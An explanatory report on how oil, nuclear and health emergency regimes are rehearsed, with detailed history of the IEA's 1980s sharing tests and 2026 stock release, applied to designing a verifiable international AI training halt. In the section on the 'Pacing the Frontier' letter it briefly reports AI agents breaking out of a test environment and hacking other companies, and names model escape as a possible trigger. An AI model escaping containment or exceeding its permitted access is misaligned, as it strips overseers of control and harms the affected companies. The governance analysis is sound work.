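# International emergency exercises in oil, nuclear safety and health, and how to rehearse a coordinated AI halt

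## Dormant emergency regimes and the exercises that test them

An international emergency exercise is a rehearsal in which governments and international organisations practise their response to a crisis that crosses borders. Three bodies have long run such exercises. The International Energy Agency (IEA), founded in 1974, coordinates releases of emergency oil stocks among its member countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relays warnings and requests for help after a nuclear accident. The World Health Organization (WHO) runs the system through which states report outbreaks that could spread abroad. Each maintains a dormant emergency regime, which here means the standing rules, contacts and resources that states activate only in a crisis. The condition or decision that activates the regime is its trigger.

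Some AI researchers and company employees now want a similar emergency arrangement for artificial intelligence, so that developers in several countries could together slow or stop training their most powerful systems. No such arrangement exists. Oil, nuclear safety and health offer decades of experience in keeping rarely used arrangements in working order, so they seem reasonable places to look first, though the analogy has limits.

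### Why an idle regime decays

People quickly notice faults in a service that runs every day. If a payroll office loses its bank details, employees will report the problem at the end of the month. An emergency arrangement can stop working without anyone noticing, because nobody is using it. The official who knew the procedure takes another post, and her successor inherits a folder and a telephone number at a ministry that has since merged with another. A statute that let the minister order a release expires, or names an agency that parliament has abolished. Each loss is small, and the regime still looks the same on paper.

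IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* lists six collective actions (joint decisions to release stocks or take equivalent measures) since 1974: one each in 1991, 2005 and 2011, two in 2022, and the largest in March 2026. The first two were fourteen years apart. If one in five of the responsible officials left each year, a rate chosen only for illustration, about 4% of those who handled the first release would remain for the second. Knowledge of how to release the oil can therefore be lost while the stocks are still usable. A release can also fail for lack of legal authority, because in many member countries companies hold part of the emergency stocks, and these become available only when the government authorises their use.

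Article 4 of the amended International Health Regulations, in the text published by the Council of the EU, addresses part of this problem by requiring that states' contact details be "continuously updated and annually confirmed". A yearly confirmation catches a dead address, but it takes a test alert to find out whether the person at that address will recognise an alert at three in the morning and know whom to wake.

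### What the three regimes oblige states to do

The oil regime is based on the 1974 Agreement on an International Energy Program. Each IEA member must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of its net oil imports and be ready to join a collective response to a severe disruption. Canada, Mexico and Norway are exempt from the stockholding requirement because they are net exporters. Governments can largely choose the form of their stocks, which may belong to the state, a special agency or companies. Once members agree on a collective action, each contributes in proportion to its share of their total oil consumption. They can do so by releasing stocks, curbing demand, switching fuels or raising production. Members also review one another's stockholding arrangements every five years, but these reviews test the stocks more than the people who would carry out a response.

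Two conventions adopted in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl accident, cover nuclear emergencies. Under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, a state must warn others of an accident whose radioactive release may cross its borders. The Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency sets out how states request and offer help. Neither puts the IAEA in command. According to the IAEA (2025), states designate contact points (national offices that must receive and answer emergency messages), exchange information over a secure platform, share radiation measurements, and coordinate protective steps such as evacuation, iodine tablets and food restrictions.

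The International Health Regulations (IHR) of 2005 have the widest reach, with 197 states parties. Each state must build the capacity to prevent, detect, assess, notify and report health events within five years of the rules taking effect for it, and must then maintain that capacity. It must also keep a national focal point in touch with WHO. The World Health Assembly amended the regulations on 1 June 2024. Phelan and Gostin (2025), in *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*, call this the most significant reform since the 2005 text and stress that equity and solidarity are now explicit principles for interpreting the regulations. The more practical additions for emergency response are a "pandemic emergency" category and a National IHR Authority in each state.

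The amendments entered into force in September 2025, but not for every state. *Update from the World Health Organization*, a set of WHO slides by Shideed and Barragán Montes compiled after Palestine joined in December 2025, lists 184 states as bound by them. Nine others, including the United States, Brazil, Italy and Argentina, remained on the text produced by a smaller round of amendments in 2022. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia were still on the 2014 version. The slides give no reasons, and some of these governments may just have needed more time for parliamentary approval.

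In HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), the health and state departments rejected the amendments on the grounds that the new text would let WHO order global lockdowns and travel restrictions. This overstates the legal position, since WHO's formal instrument in an emergency is a recommendation, but it shows how a government can come to fear giving another body the power to start emergency measures. The United States then left WHO on 22 January 2026 and, according to The Citizen's *WHO regrets US withdrawal, warns of global health risks* (2026), intends to work on disease surveillance directly with other countries. A withdrawal like this can leave a major country off an emergency contact list even when the list is up to date.

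States are also still arguing over who supervises the health regime. The 2024 amendments created a committee of states parties to oversee implementation, whose first meeting is scheduled for 31 August to 2 September 2026. Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026) objected in *Draft ToR of IHR Implementation Committee Risks Compromising States Parties' Oversight* that the committee's draft terms of reference would weaken governments' control over the WHO secretariat.

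### The steps of a response

The three regimes use different terms, but a response under any of them can be described in seven steps: detect, notify, assess, decide, implement, verify and stand down. Detection is easiest for oil, because lost supply shows up in a market that traders watch all day. It is harder for disease, so the IHR require standing surveillance. To assess the scale of an oil disruption, the IEA secretariat estimates the lost supply, available commercial stocks and spare production capacity, and consults producer governments. It can also draw on a board of industry experts.

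The regimes differ most over who decides. IEA members decide together. In health, WHO's Director-General determines whether an event is an international emergency, and states then choose their own measures. In a nuclear accident there may be no collective decision, because each government protects its own population while the IAEA coordinates information and assistance. Implementation is the physical response, such as deploying tankers, ambulances or field laboratories. Verification means checking that the promised measures happened and worked. Standing down means ending them in an orderly way, which for an oil importer includes rebuilding any stocks that have fallen below the 90-day minimum.

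Each step depends on the ones before it, so a single unnoticed fault can stop the whole sequence, and the sequence is less reliable than any one step. If each of the first six steps worked nine times in ten, and failures were independent, the sequence up to verification would succeed only about 53% of the time. Real failures are probably not independent, since an understaffed ministry is likely to fail at several steps at once, so the figure is only a rough guide.

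In an accident or an outbreak, notification can fail because a state may have reasons to hide the event. In an AI halt, the main difficulty would be verification, since each government would have reason to suspect that its rival was still training in secret, and the checks would have to withstand deliberate deception. This is an inference, because nobody has run such a halt, but it means that oil, nuclear and health exercises are least useful for rehearsing verification, the step that would matter most.

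### Types of exercise and what each can test

WHO distinguishes tabletop exercises, which are discussion-based, from operations-based exercises, in which people do part of their actual job. The operations-based types are drills, functional exercises and full-scale (or field) exercises. In most exercises, the organisers feed in injects, pieces of scenario information that participants must respond to, and afterwards write an after-action report on what worked, what failed and who must fix it.

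| Type | What participants do | Steps it can test | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Discuss what they would do in a scenario, without moving people or equipment | Assess, decide, stand down | Whether messages arrive and anyone acts on them |
| Drill | Practise one function repeatedly, such as answering an alert | Usually notify; in principle any single step | The hand-over from one step to the next |
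| Functional exercise | Work from their emergency posts on simulated messages, with no deployment in the field | Notify, assess, decide, and the orders that begin implementation | Physical implementation |
| Full-scale exercise | Activate their actual emergency structures in real time | Notify through to verify, and stand down if time allows | Unprompted detection, and decisions that carry a real cost |

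Assigning steps to types is a matter of judgement, and the existing programmes do not fit the types neatly. The IEA's exercise has two parts. The first runs entirely by email to test communications and data collection, and is close to a drill. The second, held in Paris, trains delegates in the decision process and is closer to a tabletop. The IAEA's Convention Exercises (ConvEx) have three levels. ConvEx-1 tests whether contact points answer at any hour and how fast, ConvEx-2 tests specific parts of the system, such as requests for assistance, and ConvEx-3 is a full-scale exercise.

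Every type of exercise has two weaknesses. Participants usually know that an exercise is coming, so even a full-scale one does little to test whether anyone would notice the first sign of a real emergency. The decisions also have no real consequences, and a minister loses nothing by releasing imaginary oil. An exercise can therefore show that the people with authority know how to decide, but not that they would be willing to. Willingness may be the harder problem for an AI halt, because companies and governments could lose a great deal.

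### What a coordinated AI halt would be

In a coordinated AI halt, developers in several states agree to stop specified frontier AI training, and outsiders verify that they have stopped. "Frontier" refers to the most capable systems of the day, and training is the computation that sets a model's internal parameters. One company suspending its own training does not qualify, because no other developer has agreed to stop and no outsider has verified the suspension. A coordinated halt would not require anyone to switch off models already in use.

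The most detailed design for such a stop is a draft treaty of November 2025 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that has long warned of extinction risk from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. These two governments would form the initial Executive Council, which would decide by consensus, and either could veto the decisions of the technical body beneath it. Other states would join the coalition, and some might later join the council.

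The draft limits training by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on numbers with a fractional part, in a training run. Parties would prohibit any run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. A tighter ceiling of 10^23 would apply to further training of existing models. The 10^24 limit is low by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Developers could keep running both models but could not lawfully train new ones with that much computation.

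To check compliance with the limits, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and inspect how their owners use them. No one could keep more computing power outside monitored sites than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the draft's figures, 16 H100s at their full rated speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would need two years to reach the prohibition threshold of 10^24 FLOP, but only about a week to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22. The rule therefore helps considerably to enforce the prohibition but does much less to enforce monitoring, because someone with a small unregistered cluster could cross the lower threshold in a week or two.

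A fixed limit on computation also becomes less restrictive over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability threefold each year, so after two years a run at the limit would achieve what takes nine times as much computation today. They would therefore restrict some AI research. They would also let the head of the technical body change the thresholds immediately where delay poses a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. This power is the part of the draft closest to the emergency procedures of the older regimes, and it would be an obvious one to rehearse.

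But the draft mostly describes a standing prohibition that might last decades, and Scher and colleagues argue against waiting and pausing later. They say that nobody can reliably predict when a system will acquire dangerous capabilities, and that once such a system exists, governments must control its use as well as its training. This is a serious objection to any dormant halt. It is strongest if the trigger is the dangerous capability itself, and somewhat weaker if the trigger is an earlier warning, such as a model escaping its test environment. Either way, the chip registers and inspectors would have to be in place beforehand. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and suggest building towards it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building.

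The second proposal, "Pacing the Frontier", is much shorter and has far more support inside the industry. It is an open letter by employees of frontier AI companies, published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked into other companies. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Both companies endorsed the letter.

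Employees of frontier AI labs have signed an open letter, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They think AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They say each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They do not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, though a halt would be the most extreme use of the tools they want.

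The letter in effect asks for a dormant emergency regime. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, a signatory quoted by thezvi, wrote of the capacity for verifiable international coordination: "Maybe we never need to use it." The letter does not specify what the tools would be, who could activate them or how anyone would check compliance, and that vagueness probably helped it attract so many signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought it far too weak, and doubted that the security measures and oversight it mentions would help at all against self-improving machines. Support also varied between companies. By one rough count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, against 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory, and thezvi noted the absence of Elon Musk's xAI.

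Geoff Penington of OpenAI signed too, but warned of antitrust problems. Competition law can forbid rival companies from agreeing to hold back their products, so laboratories that stopped together without a government's authority might be breaking the law. For an oil company in a similar position, a statute and a ministry determine when it may release its stocks. Legislators would have to write a similar law for AI developers before an exercise could test it.

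## The IEA's oil-sharing tests, 1976 to 1985

The IEA's early exercises rehearsed sharing oil between members, which is harder than releasing stocks. The 1974 agreement created an Emergency Sharing System, through which members that had lost much of their oil could claim supplies from members that had lost less. Members have never activated it, so the evidence about it comes mostly from simulations called Allocation Systems Tests (ASTs), which began in 1976. Staff from the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, attended design meetings for the fourth and fifth tests and watched the tests run. They assessed only American participation, so their accounts largely leave out any failings by other members.

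### How the sharing system worked

According to GAO's *Unresolved Issues Remain Concerning U.S. Participation in the International Energy Agency* (1981), the IEA secretariat triggered oil sharing by finding that one member, or the whole group, had lost or could expect to lose at least 7% of its oil supply, measured against consumption in a recent four-quarter period. The finding took effect unless the Governing Board, on which all member governments sit, rejected it within eight days, so a government that opposed activation had to persuade the others quickly. Members then had fifteen days to act.

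Each member would first cut its own demand by 7%, or by 10% if the supply loss reached 12%. It would also draw on its reserves in proportion to its share of the group's imports. Its "supply right" was its normal consumption minus these two amounts. A member with more oil than its supply right had to give up the surplus, called its "allocation obligation", and a member with less was entitled to receive the difference, called its "allocation right".

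GAO reproduced a worked example by Dieter Kempermann of the IEA secretariat, in which five countries together lose 9% of their supply. The figures are in thousands of barrels a day.

| Country | Normal consumption | Normal imports | Supply after the disruption | Supply right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 2,500 | 5,625 | 5,497 | Gives up 128 |
| B | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,700 | 1,793 | Receives 93 |
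| C | 1,000 | 1,000 | 850 | 897 | Receives 47 |
| D | 500 | 500 | 425 | 448 | Receives 23 |
| E | 500 | 0 | 500 | 465 | Gives up 35 |

Country A has lost 375 of its own supply. A 7% cut in demand lowers its permitted consumption to 5,580. The group must take 200 from reserves, and A's share of that is 83, because it accounts for 2,500 of the 6,000 the group normally imports. This leaves a supply right of 5,497, so A must give up another 128 even though it is already short of oil. The United States resembled country A. It would gain from the system if producers aimed an embargo at it, as they had in 1973, but in most other disruptions it would have to divert oil to its allies. The system therefore depended heavily on whether the US government would divert that oil.

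The IEA system had three ways of moving the oil. In a Type 1 allocation, companies rearranged their own shipments as they saw fit. In Type 2, they offered or requested cargoes through the IEA, where a group of oil-company experts matched the two. In Type 3, which was compulsory, the IEA would tell a government with an unmet obligation to order its companies to ship oil. The IEA expected Types 1 and 2 to move the vast majority of the oil. But the large companies had said from the start that they would volunteer oil only if their governments ran "fair-sharing" programmes, which spread the loss across all companies in a country. Without one, a company that sent a cargo abroad could lose business to a rival that had kept its own.

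### What the first three tests left out

The IEA held a limited test in 1976 and fuller ones in 1978 and 1980. After the third test it judged the system workable, but staff in one branch of the US Department of Energy disagreed. In a March 1981 appraisal, they reported that oil had disappeared from the calculations during the test, that discrepancies in the data had forced the secretariat to rely on subjective estimates, and that the system had no means of settling disputes over price. Other officials in the department thought the appraisal too harsh, but GAO found the problems serious enough to cast doubt on the system's readiness.

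The data problem alone could have delayed activation by hiding a real shortage. Between March 1979 and April 1980, members' monthly reports overestimated their available supply by 4.2% on average, more than half of the 7% loss needed to trigger the system.

Price also caused trouble in the real market. In the spring of 1979 Sweden lost more than 7% of its supply and asked the IEA to activate the system. The secretariat consulted the Swedish government and the companies, concluded that there was no real emergency, and expected the shortage to ease if Sweden took domestic steps such as raising its price ceilings. That year's Iranian crisis raised world oil prices by 160%, although supply across the group did not fall by 7%. Much of the harm came through price, which the trigger did not measure and the tests had not included.

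After the 1980 test, all members agreed to consider adding price to the next one. GAO's *Determination of Oil Price in the International Emergency Sharing System* (1982) largely describes how they failed to add it. Most governments and companies wanted to include price because they thought it might be the critical problem in an emergency, and that companies could hardly share oil without some idea of how to price it. The United States, West Germany and several American oil companies objected that negotiators with no money at stake might not behave as they would in a crisis, and that a test could establish false pricing standards. Supporters asked why simulated behaviour should be less reliable on price than on everything else the tests covered, and the offers of oil in a test were indeed just as hypothetical.

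The objection was also commercial. The IEA's emergency manual called for sharing oil at term prices, which are fixed by contract and are usually lower in a shortage than spot prices for immediate sale. American companies expected most oil in an emergency to trade at high spot prices and did not want to sell for less. The US government wanted members to settle this question of principle before any test of price. They could not, and in October 1982 the IEA's emergency group recommended running the test without price.

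### AST-4: a large simulated crisis

The fourth test took 17 months to prepare and ran for eight weeks in May and June 1983, with all 21 members taking part. Its scenario, described in GAO's *Assessment of U.S. Participation in the International Energy Agency's Fourth Test* (1983), was set in 1981. A partial blockage of the Strait of Hormuz halved supplies from the Persian Gulf, and sabotage cut Nigeria's supplies by 75%. IEA members lost 16% of their oil, or 4.9 million barrels a day, more than in any real disruption up to then. The formula required twelve members to supply the other nine. The United States had to supply the most oil, and Japan was entitled to receive the most.

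The test assumed that governments already agreed politically, so nobody had to decide whether to activate the system. No tanker changed course, no consumer used less fuel, and companies offered cargoes without negotiating a price. Participants still had to collect data, calculate each country's position, and make and match offers. Governments also simulated whatever national measures they chose.

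The Reagan administration chose to rely on the market. Using its model, the Department of Energy calculated that the United States had to cut its oil consumption of about 16 million barrels a day by 2.4 million, and that a rise in the oil price from $38 to $98 a barrel would achieve this within two months. The department forecast that the economy would be 5 to 6% smaller for the rest of the year and that about two million more people would be out of work. It assumed that companies and consumers would not hoard oil, although they would have had good reason to in this scenario.

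The American plan also depended on its allies leaving part of their own adjustment to higher prices. The IEA formula required them to cut consumption by 2.7 million barrels a day, but the department assumed that they would cover only 1.7 million of that through regulations and reserves. If they had covered the full amount that way, the world price would not have reached $98 and American consumption would not have fallen far enough.

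### What AST-4 exposed

American companies voluntarily offered 8.1 million tonnes of oil against an obligation of 3.1 million, and the Department of Energy concluded that a fair-sharing programme had not been necessary. GAO's breakdown of the offers made the voluntary system look weaker. Major companies that worked regularly with the IEA offered 2.9 million tonnes, of which the matching group could place 1.8 million. Ten of the fourteen majors that made offers had told the department beforehand that they would need fair sharing, or had assumed during the test that it was in place. These ten supplied 95% of the majors' matched oil. By GAO's figures, the other four would have covered only about 3% of the American obligation.

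The remaining 5.1 million tonnes came from companies new to the tests. The department had invited them less than two weeks before the start. One of them accounted for more than two-thirds of this oil. It offered more than it had imported into the United States in all of 1981, and had not reduced its stocks or supplies to reflect the scenario. One of its officials told GAO that it had made the offers only on the assumption that the oil would fetch a better price than at home. The IEA rejected the original offers because they lacked information, and its staff and industry experts drew up new ones from their own estimates.

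The US government was also divided. The Energy Department's emergency office, its international office and the State Department disagreed about what the country had promised its allies, and never took the dispute to a higher level. Less than a week before the test, the State Department sent over an analysis that contradicted the assumption that the market would adjust smoothly. The official who ran the American side from day to day admitted that he had not read the test guide until after the test began.

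These divisions affected decisions about the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stockpile. At first the department kept filling it, even with oil at $98. Two weeks into the test, after criticism from state governments and Congress, it announced that most foreign suppliers had cancelled their deliveries to the reserve under clauses for events beyond their control. More than two-thirds of this oil came from Britain, where the scenario had disrupted nothing, and the British government refused to change its export figures to match. The assumed cancellations cut the American obligation by 54%, from 6.8 to 3.1 million tonnes. A senior official at the department said he had wanted a quick way to stop filling the reserve, but some IEA officials and observers believed the aim was to reduce what the United States owed.

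Allied governments and the secretariat told American officials, in meetings and privately, that they doubted the US commitment to the system. Several groups that evaluated the test thought relying on unlimited price rises was inconsistent with members' obligations. Ten US states that took part were almost unanimous that Washington would have to help people who could not afford fuel. They simulated the passage of an aid bill through Congress, but the administration's senior economic officials did not take part and the department gave no answer.

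AST-4 found many faults in a short time, and governments corrected some of them. GAO's *Status of U.S. Participation in the International Energy Agency's Emergency Sharing System* (1985) lists two changes directly related to the complaints. IEA members agreed on a flexible pricing guideline in December 1983, and in February 1984 the United States announced that it would generally release large amounts of oil from its reserve early in a severe disruption. The United States still had no fair-sharing programme, although 12 of the 15 American oil companies GAO surveyed wanted the government to take some role in sharing the burden, or at least be ready to.

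### How AST-5 became a test of mechanics

For the next test, a U.S. House committee recommended more state participation, a realistic review of emergency policy, and either a fair-sharing system or readiness to issue compulsory supply orders. According to GAO's *Assessment of U.S. Participation in the Fifth Allocation System Test* (1987), the administration instead pressed the IEA to make training in international procedures the only purpose of the test, AST-5.

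A State Department official acknowledged to GAO that criticism of AST-4 was part of the reason. The United States wanted to perform well and appear a credible partner. It was also trying to persuade other members to rely more on stocks and less on sharing, and feared another controversial test would hurt that effort. Some Energy Department officials denied that avoiding controversy was an aim, but a briefing memorandum for their deputy secretary listed it as one.

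The results of a market-based policy in a crisis depend on how buyers, sellers and drivers behave when frightened, and American officials' stated argument was that no test could reproduce this. A sound policy might therefore fail in a simulation and mislead observers about its merits. The officials preferred the IEA's reviews of each country's emergency programme, which they expected to be more informative.

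GAO called this position "an oversimplification". It agreed that an exercise could not include the real responses of millions of consumers, and that a market policy was particularly hard to simulate. But researchers and armed forces often use market surveys and war games to study how people react in artificial settings. Economic models can estimate the effects of a price rise. Governments can also test the procedures they would use to carry out a policy, which may show whether they could carry it out at all. Energy Department officials answered that a proper study of psychology would take more preparation and money than other members would accept.

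Both sides had a point about prediction, but GAO had the stronger argument about procedure. The compulsory supply orders, the American fallback if companies did not volunteer enough oil, had gaps that a test could have exposed without simulating anyone's state of mind. Under existing rules, a company could escape an order by refusing to agree on a price or on a way to settle disputes. The Energy Department had also not decided how to choose which companies would receive orders, and some methods would have required up to two months of new data collection. The department's planners at first favoured rehearsing the orders, but its lawyers objected, partly because a close look would reveal that companies could escape them.

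The United States and others defeated proposals to simulate mandatory orders, price negotiations between companies and a common set of oil prices. Members could still test orders and prices at home. GAO reported that Sweden did simulate an order, but wrote elsewhere in the same report that no test had ever included one. The United States also opposed a lead-in phase, in which members would have practised judging a disruption and deciding on a joint stock release before the sharing system took effect. State Department planners feared that other countries might decline to release stocks even in a simulation, and set a bad precedent for a real crisis. The fear was reasonable, but as a result members completed a fifth test without rehearsing the decision to act.

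For AST-5, the United States wanted every country to assume that it had cut consumption by the required amount, with no use of stocks and all surplus oil in a common pool. All the other governments and most companies opposed this highly artificial approach, and the members compromised by making most domestic elements optional. Many countries chose to do more. West Germany and Sweden simulated rationing, at least 13 countries simulated public information campaigns, and at least five simulated fair sharing. The test was therefore much narrower for the United States than for some of its allies.

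### The oil that nobody had to ask for

AST-5 ran from 20 September to 16 November 1985 and simulated a supply loss of about 15%. It was in some respects more realistic than its predecessor. The secretariat left errors in the data and arbitrarily cancelled 24 matched offers, which forced the industry experts to reallocate 11 million barrels in about two and a half days.

The American part of the test was designed to be easy. The government assumed a release of 2.3 million barrels a day from its reserve and a 7% cut in demand for October, although it had lost only about 1 million barrels a day of imports in the disruption. It then forbade companies to add to their stocks faster than they had before the crisis, a rule it had no legal power to impose in a real crisis. Companies had to divert the surplus abroad or report it as having "no present destination", which made it available for voluntary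 offers. The secretariat did not count oil in this category as American. The United States, which had owed more than any other member in AST-4, now had a right to receive about half a million barrels a day.

In earlier tests the matching group had repeatedly pressed companies for oil, but this time it had too much. The companies could not start making offers until 17 October, and by then much of that month's oil had reached or nearly reached American ports in the scenario. It would have been sensible to store that oil and divert later cargoes, but the American rule prevented this until the government partly relaxed it. The group had to return a substantial part of what the United States had "volunteered".

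Nearly all participants called the test a success. Only Italy was generally dissatisfied, arguing that leaving out price had made the test unrealistic. The test met its stated aim, since participants practised the forms, calculations and communications, and the group redirected more oil than in any previous test. The IEA's committee on emergencies also concluded that the system could handle a large disruption effectively and fairly. The American results gave little support for this conclusion, because the companies had not been free to refuse. Energy Department officials told GAO that the senior executives who would decide whether to offer oil in a crisis did not take part in the tests.

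US state governments could only observe. Kansas told the department afterwards, "you kept your word; our input was zero." The secretariat recommended considering more comprehensive tests in future, which might include company negotiations. Since 2002, however, the IEA's exercises have centred on coordinated stock releases, the approach the United States was promoting when it narrowed AST-5.

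## IEA exercises since 2002 and the real stock releases

During the 1980s and 1990s, IEA members stopped relying on plans to share oil with one another and began releasing emergency stocks onto the world market together, where buyers compete for them. This is simpler because governments don't have to calculate which country owes oil to which, or have companies send cargoes to particular allies. The IEA held its seventh and last Allocation Systems Test in 1992. Since 2002 it has run the Emergency Response Exercise (ERE), in which officials practise agreeing on a joint release. Members have released stocks together six times, so the exercises can be compared with real releases.

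### How an ERE runs

The fullest public description of the exercise is an entry the IEA supplied for the *Compendium of International Organisations' Practices*, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Preparation takes about six months. A team in the IEA secretariat writes the scenarios, with guidance from senior national delegates and oil-industry advisers.

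In the email part, called the exercise in capitals, officials answer the secretariat from their own desks. An exercise the IEA (2018) ran from 5 to 9 February 2018 seems to have been of this kind, since it tested communication and data reporting under time pressure. After a briefing, participants worked through the Initial Contingency Response Plan, the procedure for carrying out a joint release. Forty-four countries took part, including all 29 IEA members at the time, as well as China and India. The 44 countries accounted for about 70% of world oil demand, and the members alone for 46%.

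For the main exercise, delegates travel to Paris for two days at their own governments' expense. Some are senior emergency officials and others have only just been hired. They watch a disruption unfold in simulated news clips, which a professional film company makes with IEA staff as the actors. An independent expert, typically retired from the oil industry, leads the discussion. The delegates then work in small groups, led by the more experienced among them, to discuss what to do and how to carry out the response plan.

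After an exercise, participants fill in a survey, and the secretariat reports to the Standing Group on Emergency Questions, a committee of member governments. The committee's conclusions are confidential. No binding decision requires members to attend, but they generally all do.

The ERE takes much less work than its predecessor. AST-4 ran for eight weeks and required companies to offer specific cargoes, whereas ERE participants don't have to find any oil. The ERE should therefore be easy to repeat, which matters if the aim is to train new staff as old ones leave.

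### Why six years passed without an exercise

The IEA describes the programme as running every two years. It held the main part of its ninth exercise on 28 and 29 June 2018 (IEA, 2018), which is consistent with a two-year cycle starting in 2002. The tenth was not held until 19 November 2024, almost six and a half years later. More than 100 delegates attended, from member countries and from others such as Argentina, Kenya and Moldova. The IEA's announcement still called the exercises biennial and did not mention the gap.

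Part of the explanation is that the IEA postponed the 2020 exercise because of the COVID-19 pandemic, according to its entry in the OECD compendium. Travel restrictions would have ruled out a meeting in Paris, but hardly an exercise conducted by email. If the IEA ran only the email part in those years, it did not count that as an ERE.

The missing 2022 exercise is harder to explain. The most likely reason is that the staff who would have prepared it were busy with two real stock releases that spring, but this is a guess. If so, the gap did less damage than it appears to, because officials were practising on a real crisis. Anyone who joined after the releases still had a long wait for an exercise. If one in five officials left their posts each year, the rate used earlier for illustration, only about a quarter of those trained in June 2018 would have been in the same posts by November 2024.

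### The rehearsed decision and the six real ones

In the procedure that delegates rehearse, the secretariat assesses the disruption, and the Executive Director then consults the Governing Board. In a 2011 pamphlet on its response system, the IEA said this consultation could take as little as 24 hours. Its current description allows "a couple of days". Neither document sets a deadline for beginning the consultation, and the procedure has no numerical trigger like the 7% loss in the old sharing system. Members weigh the likely length and severity of the disruption, and a high price alone is not supposed to be enough reason to act.

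| Start of the disruption | Collective decision | Interval | Volume agreed, in million barrels | First deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq invades Kuwait, August 1990 | January 1991 | About 5 months | 2.5 a day | No date in the IEA's summaries |
| Hurricane Katrina, 29 August 2005 | 2 September 2005 | 4 days | 60 | No date in the IEA's summaries |
| Libyan civil war, February 2011 | 23 June 2011 | About 4 months | 60 | No date in the IEA's summaries |
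| Russia invades Ukraine, 24 February 2022 | 1 March 2022 | 5 days | 62.7 | No date in the IEA's summaries |
| The same invasion | 1 April 2022 | 36 days | About 120 | No date in the IEA's summaries |
| War in the Middle East, 28 February 2026 | 11 March 2026 | 11 days | 400 | Mid-March in Asia and Oceania, late March in the United States |

The blanks in the last column reflect a gap in the published summaries. The IEA's pamphlet gives the day of the 2005 decision and divides the volume into public stocks, company stocks, extra production and reduced demand, but it doesn't say when the first oil reached a buyer. Readers can use such summaries to judge how fast the IEA decides to act, but not how fast the oil arrives.

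Even the decision to release stocks has taken anywhere from days, in 2005 and early 2022, to months, in 1991 and 2011. Consultation probably explains little of the difference, since it is meant to take only a day or two. Most of the delay came before governments wanted a release. In early 2003, members released nothing, although a strike in Venezuela, the invasion of Iraq and strikes in Nigeria overlapped.

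According to the IEA, its two actions in 2022 released just over 180 million barrels from all members combined. GAO's *Energy Security* (2026) gives 180 million barrels for the emergency release from the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve alone. Other members supplied part of the IEA total, so much of the American release must have come on top of the US share of the collective action.

### The record release of 2026

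The sixth collective action is the best documented. War broke out on 28 February 2026, and tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz soon collapsed. The strait had carried about 20 million barrels of oil a day in 2025, a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. By 11 March, exports through it were below a tenth of their prewar level (IEA, 2026). Executive Director Fatih Birol had called an extraordinary meeting of member governments for 10 March. The next day, all 32 governments agreed to make 400 million barrels available, more than twice the total for 2022.

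The consultation therefore took about as long as stated in the 2011 pamphlet. Members then had to turn a single figure into national plans, and by 15 March the IEA (2026) had received enough plans to publish regional totals. Members in Asia and Oceania would start releasing stocks immediately, and those in the Americas and Europe would start from the end of March. Asian buyers normally took most of the oil that passed through the strait, so the staggered start also meant that the first barrels were released close to where the shortage was.

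The IEA (2026) published a table of pledges by country soon afterwards, by which time the total had grown to 426 million barrels. Canada and Mexico pledged 28 million of these through extra production, leaving about 398 million to come from stocks. The IEA could not yet say which stocks or fuels seven countries, including France and South Korea, would use. Those seven had pledged about 11% of the total. The release also tested emergency data reporting, which members rehearse by email, and the result was good, with some gaps.

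A government can make oil available by selling its own stocks, which it then has to move to a buyer. It can also lower the amount of oil that companies must hold, which lets them sell the difference. The companies' oil is already in the supply chain, so it can reach users quickly, but lowering the requirement doesn't ensure that they sell it. About 119 million barrels of the March pledges were of this second kind.

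Releases were slower for the rest of the year. In May, Daily Sabah's *Countries tapping into oil stocks at record pace* (2026) put the volume released at around 164 million barrels. By then Gulf producers had shut in more than 14 million barrels a day. On 3 October the total released was 325 million barrels. The IEA had called the stocks a buffer in March and said that reopening the strait mattered more, and it had never suggested that they could replace the lost supply. By November the world had lost a cumulative 2.8 billion barrels of Gulf oil, as Anews' *Hormuz supply shock reshaping how countries meet their energy needs* (2026) reported from the IEA's annual outlook, and members had released about one barrel for every eight lost.

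### Whether the 100 million barrels of October were new

On 2 October the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, promised to put up to 100 million barrels of crude and diesel on the market within four months. Washington had threatened to stop diesel exports to Europe unless European governments did more to lower record prices. Hürriyet Daily News' *IEA* noted that 75 million barrels of the March commitment were still outstanding and that the G7 had not said whether its figure included them, so it was unclear whether the G7 was promising additional oil.

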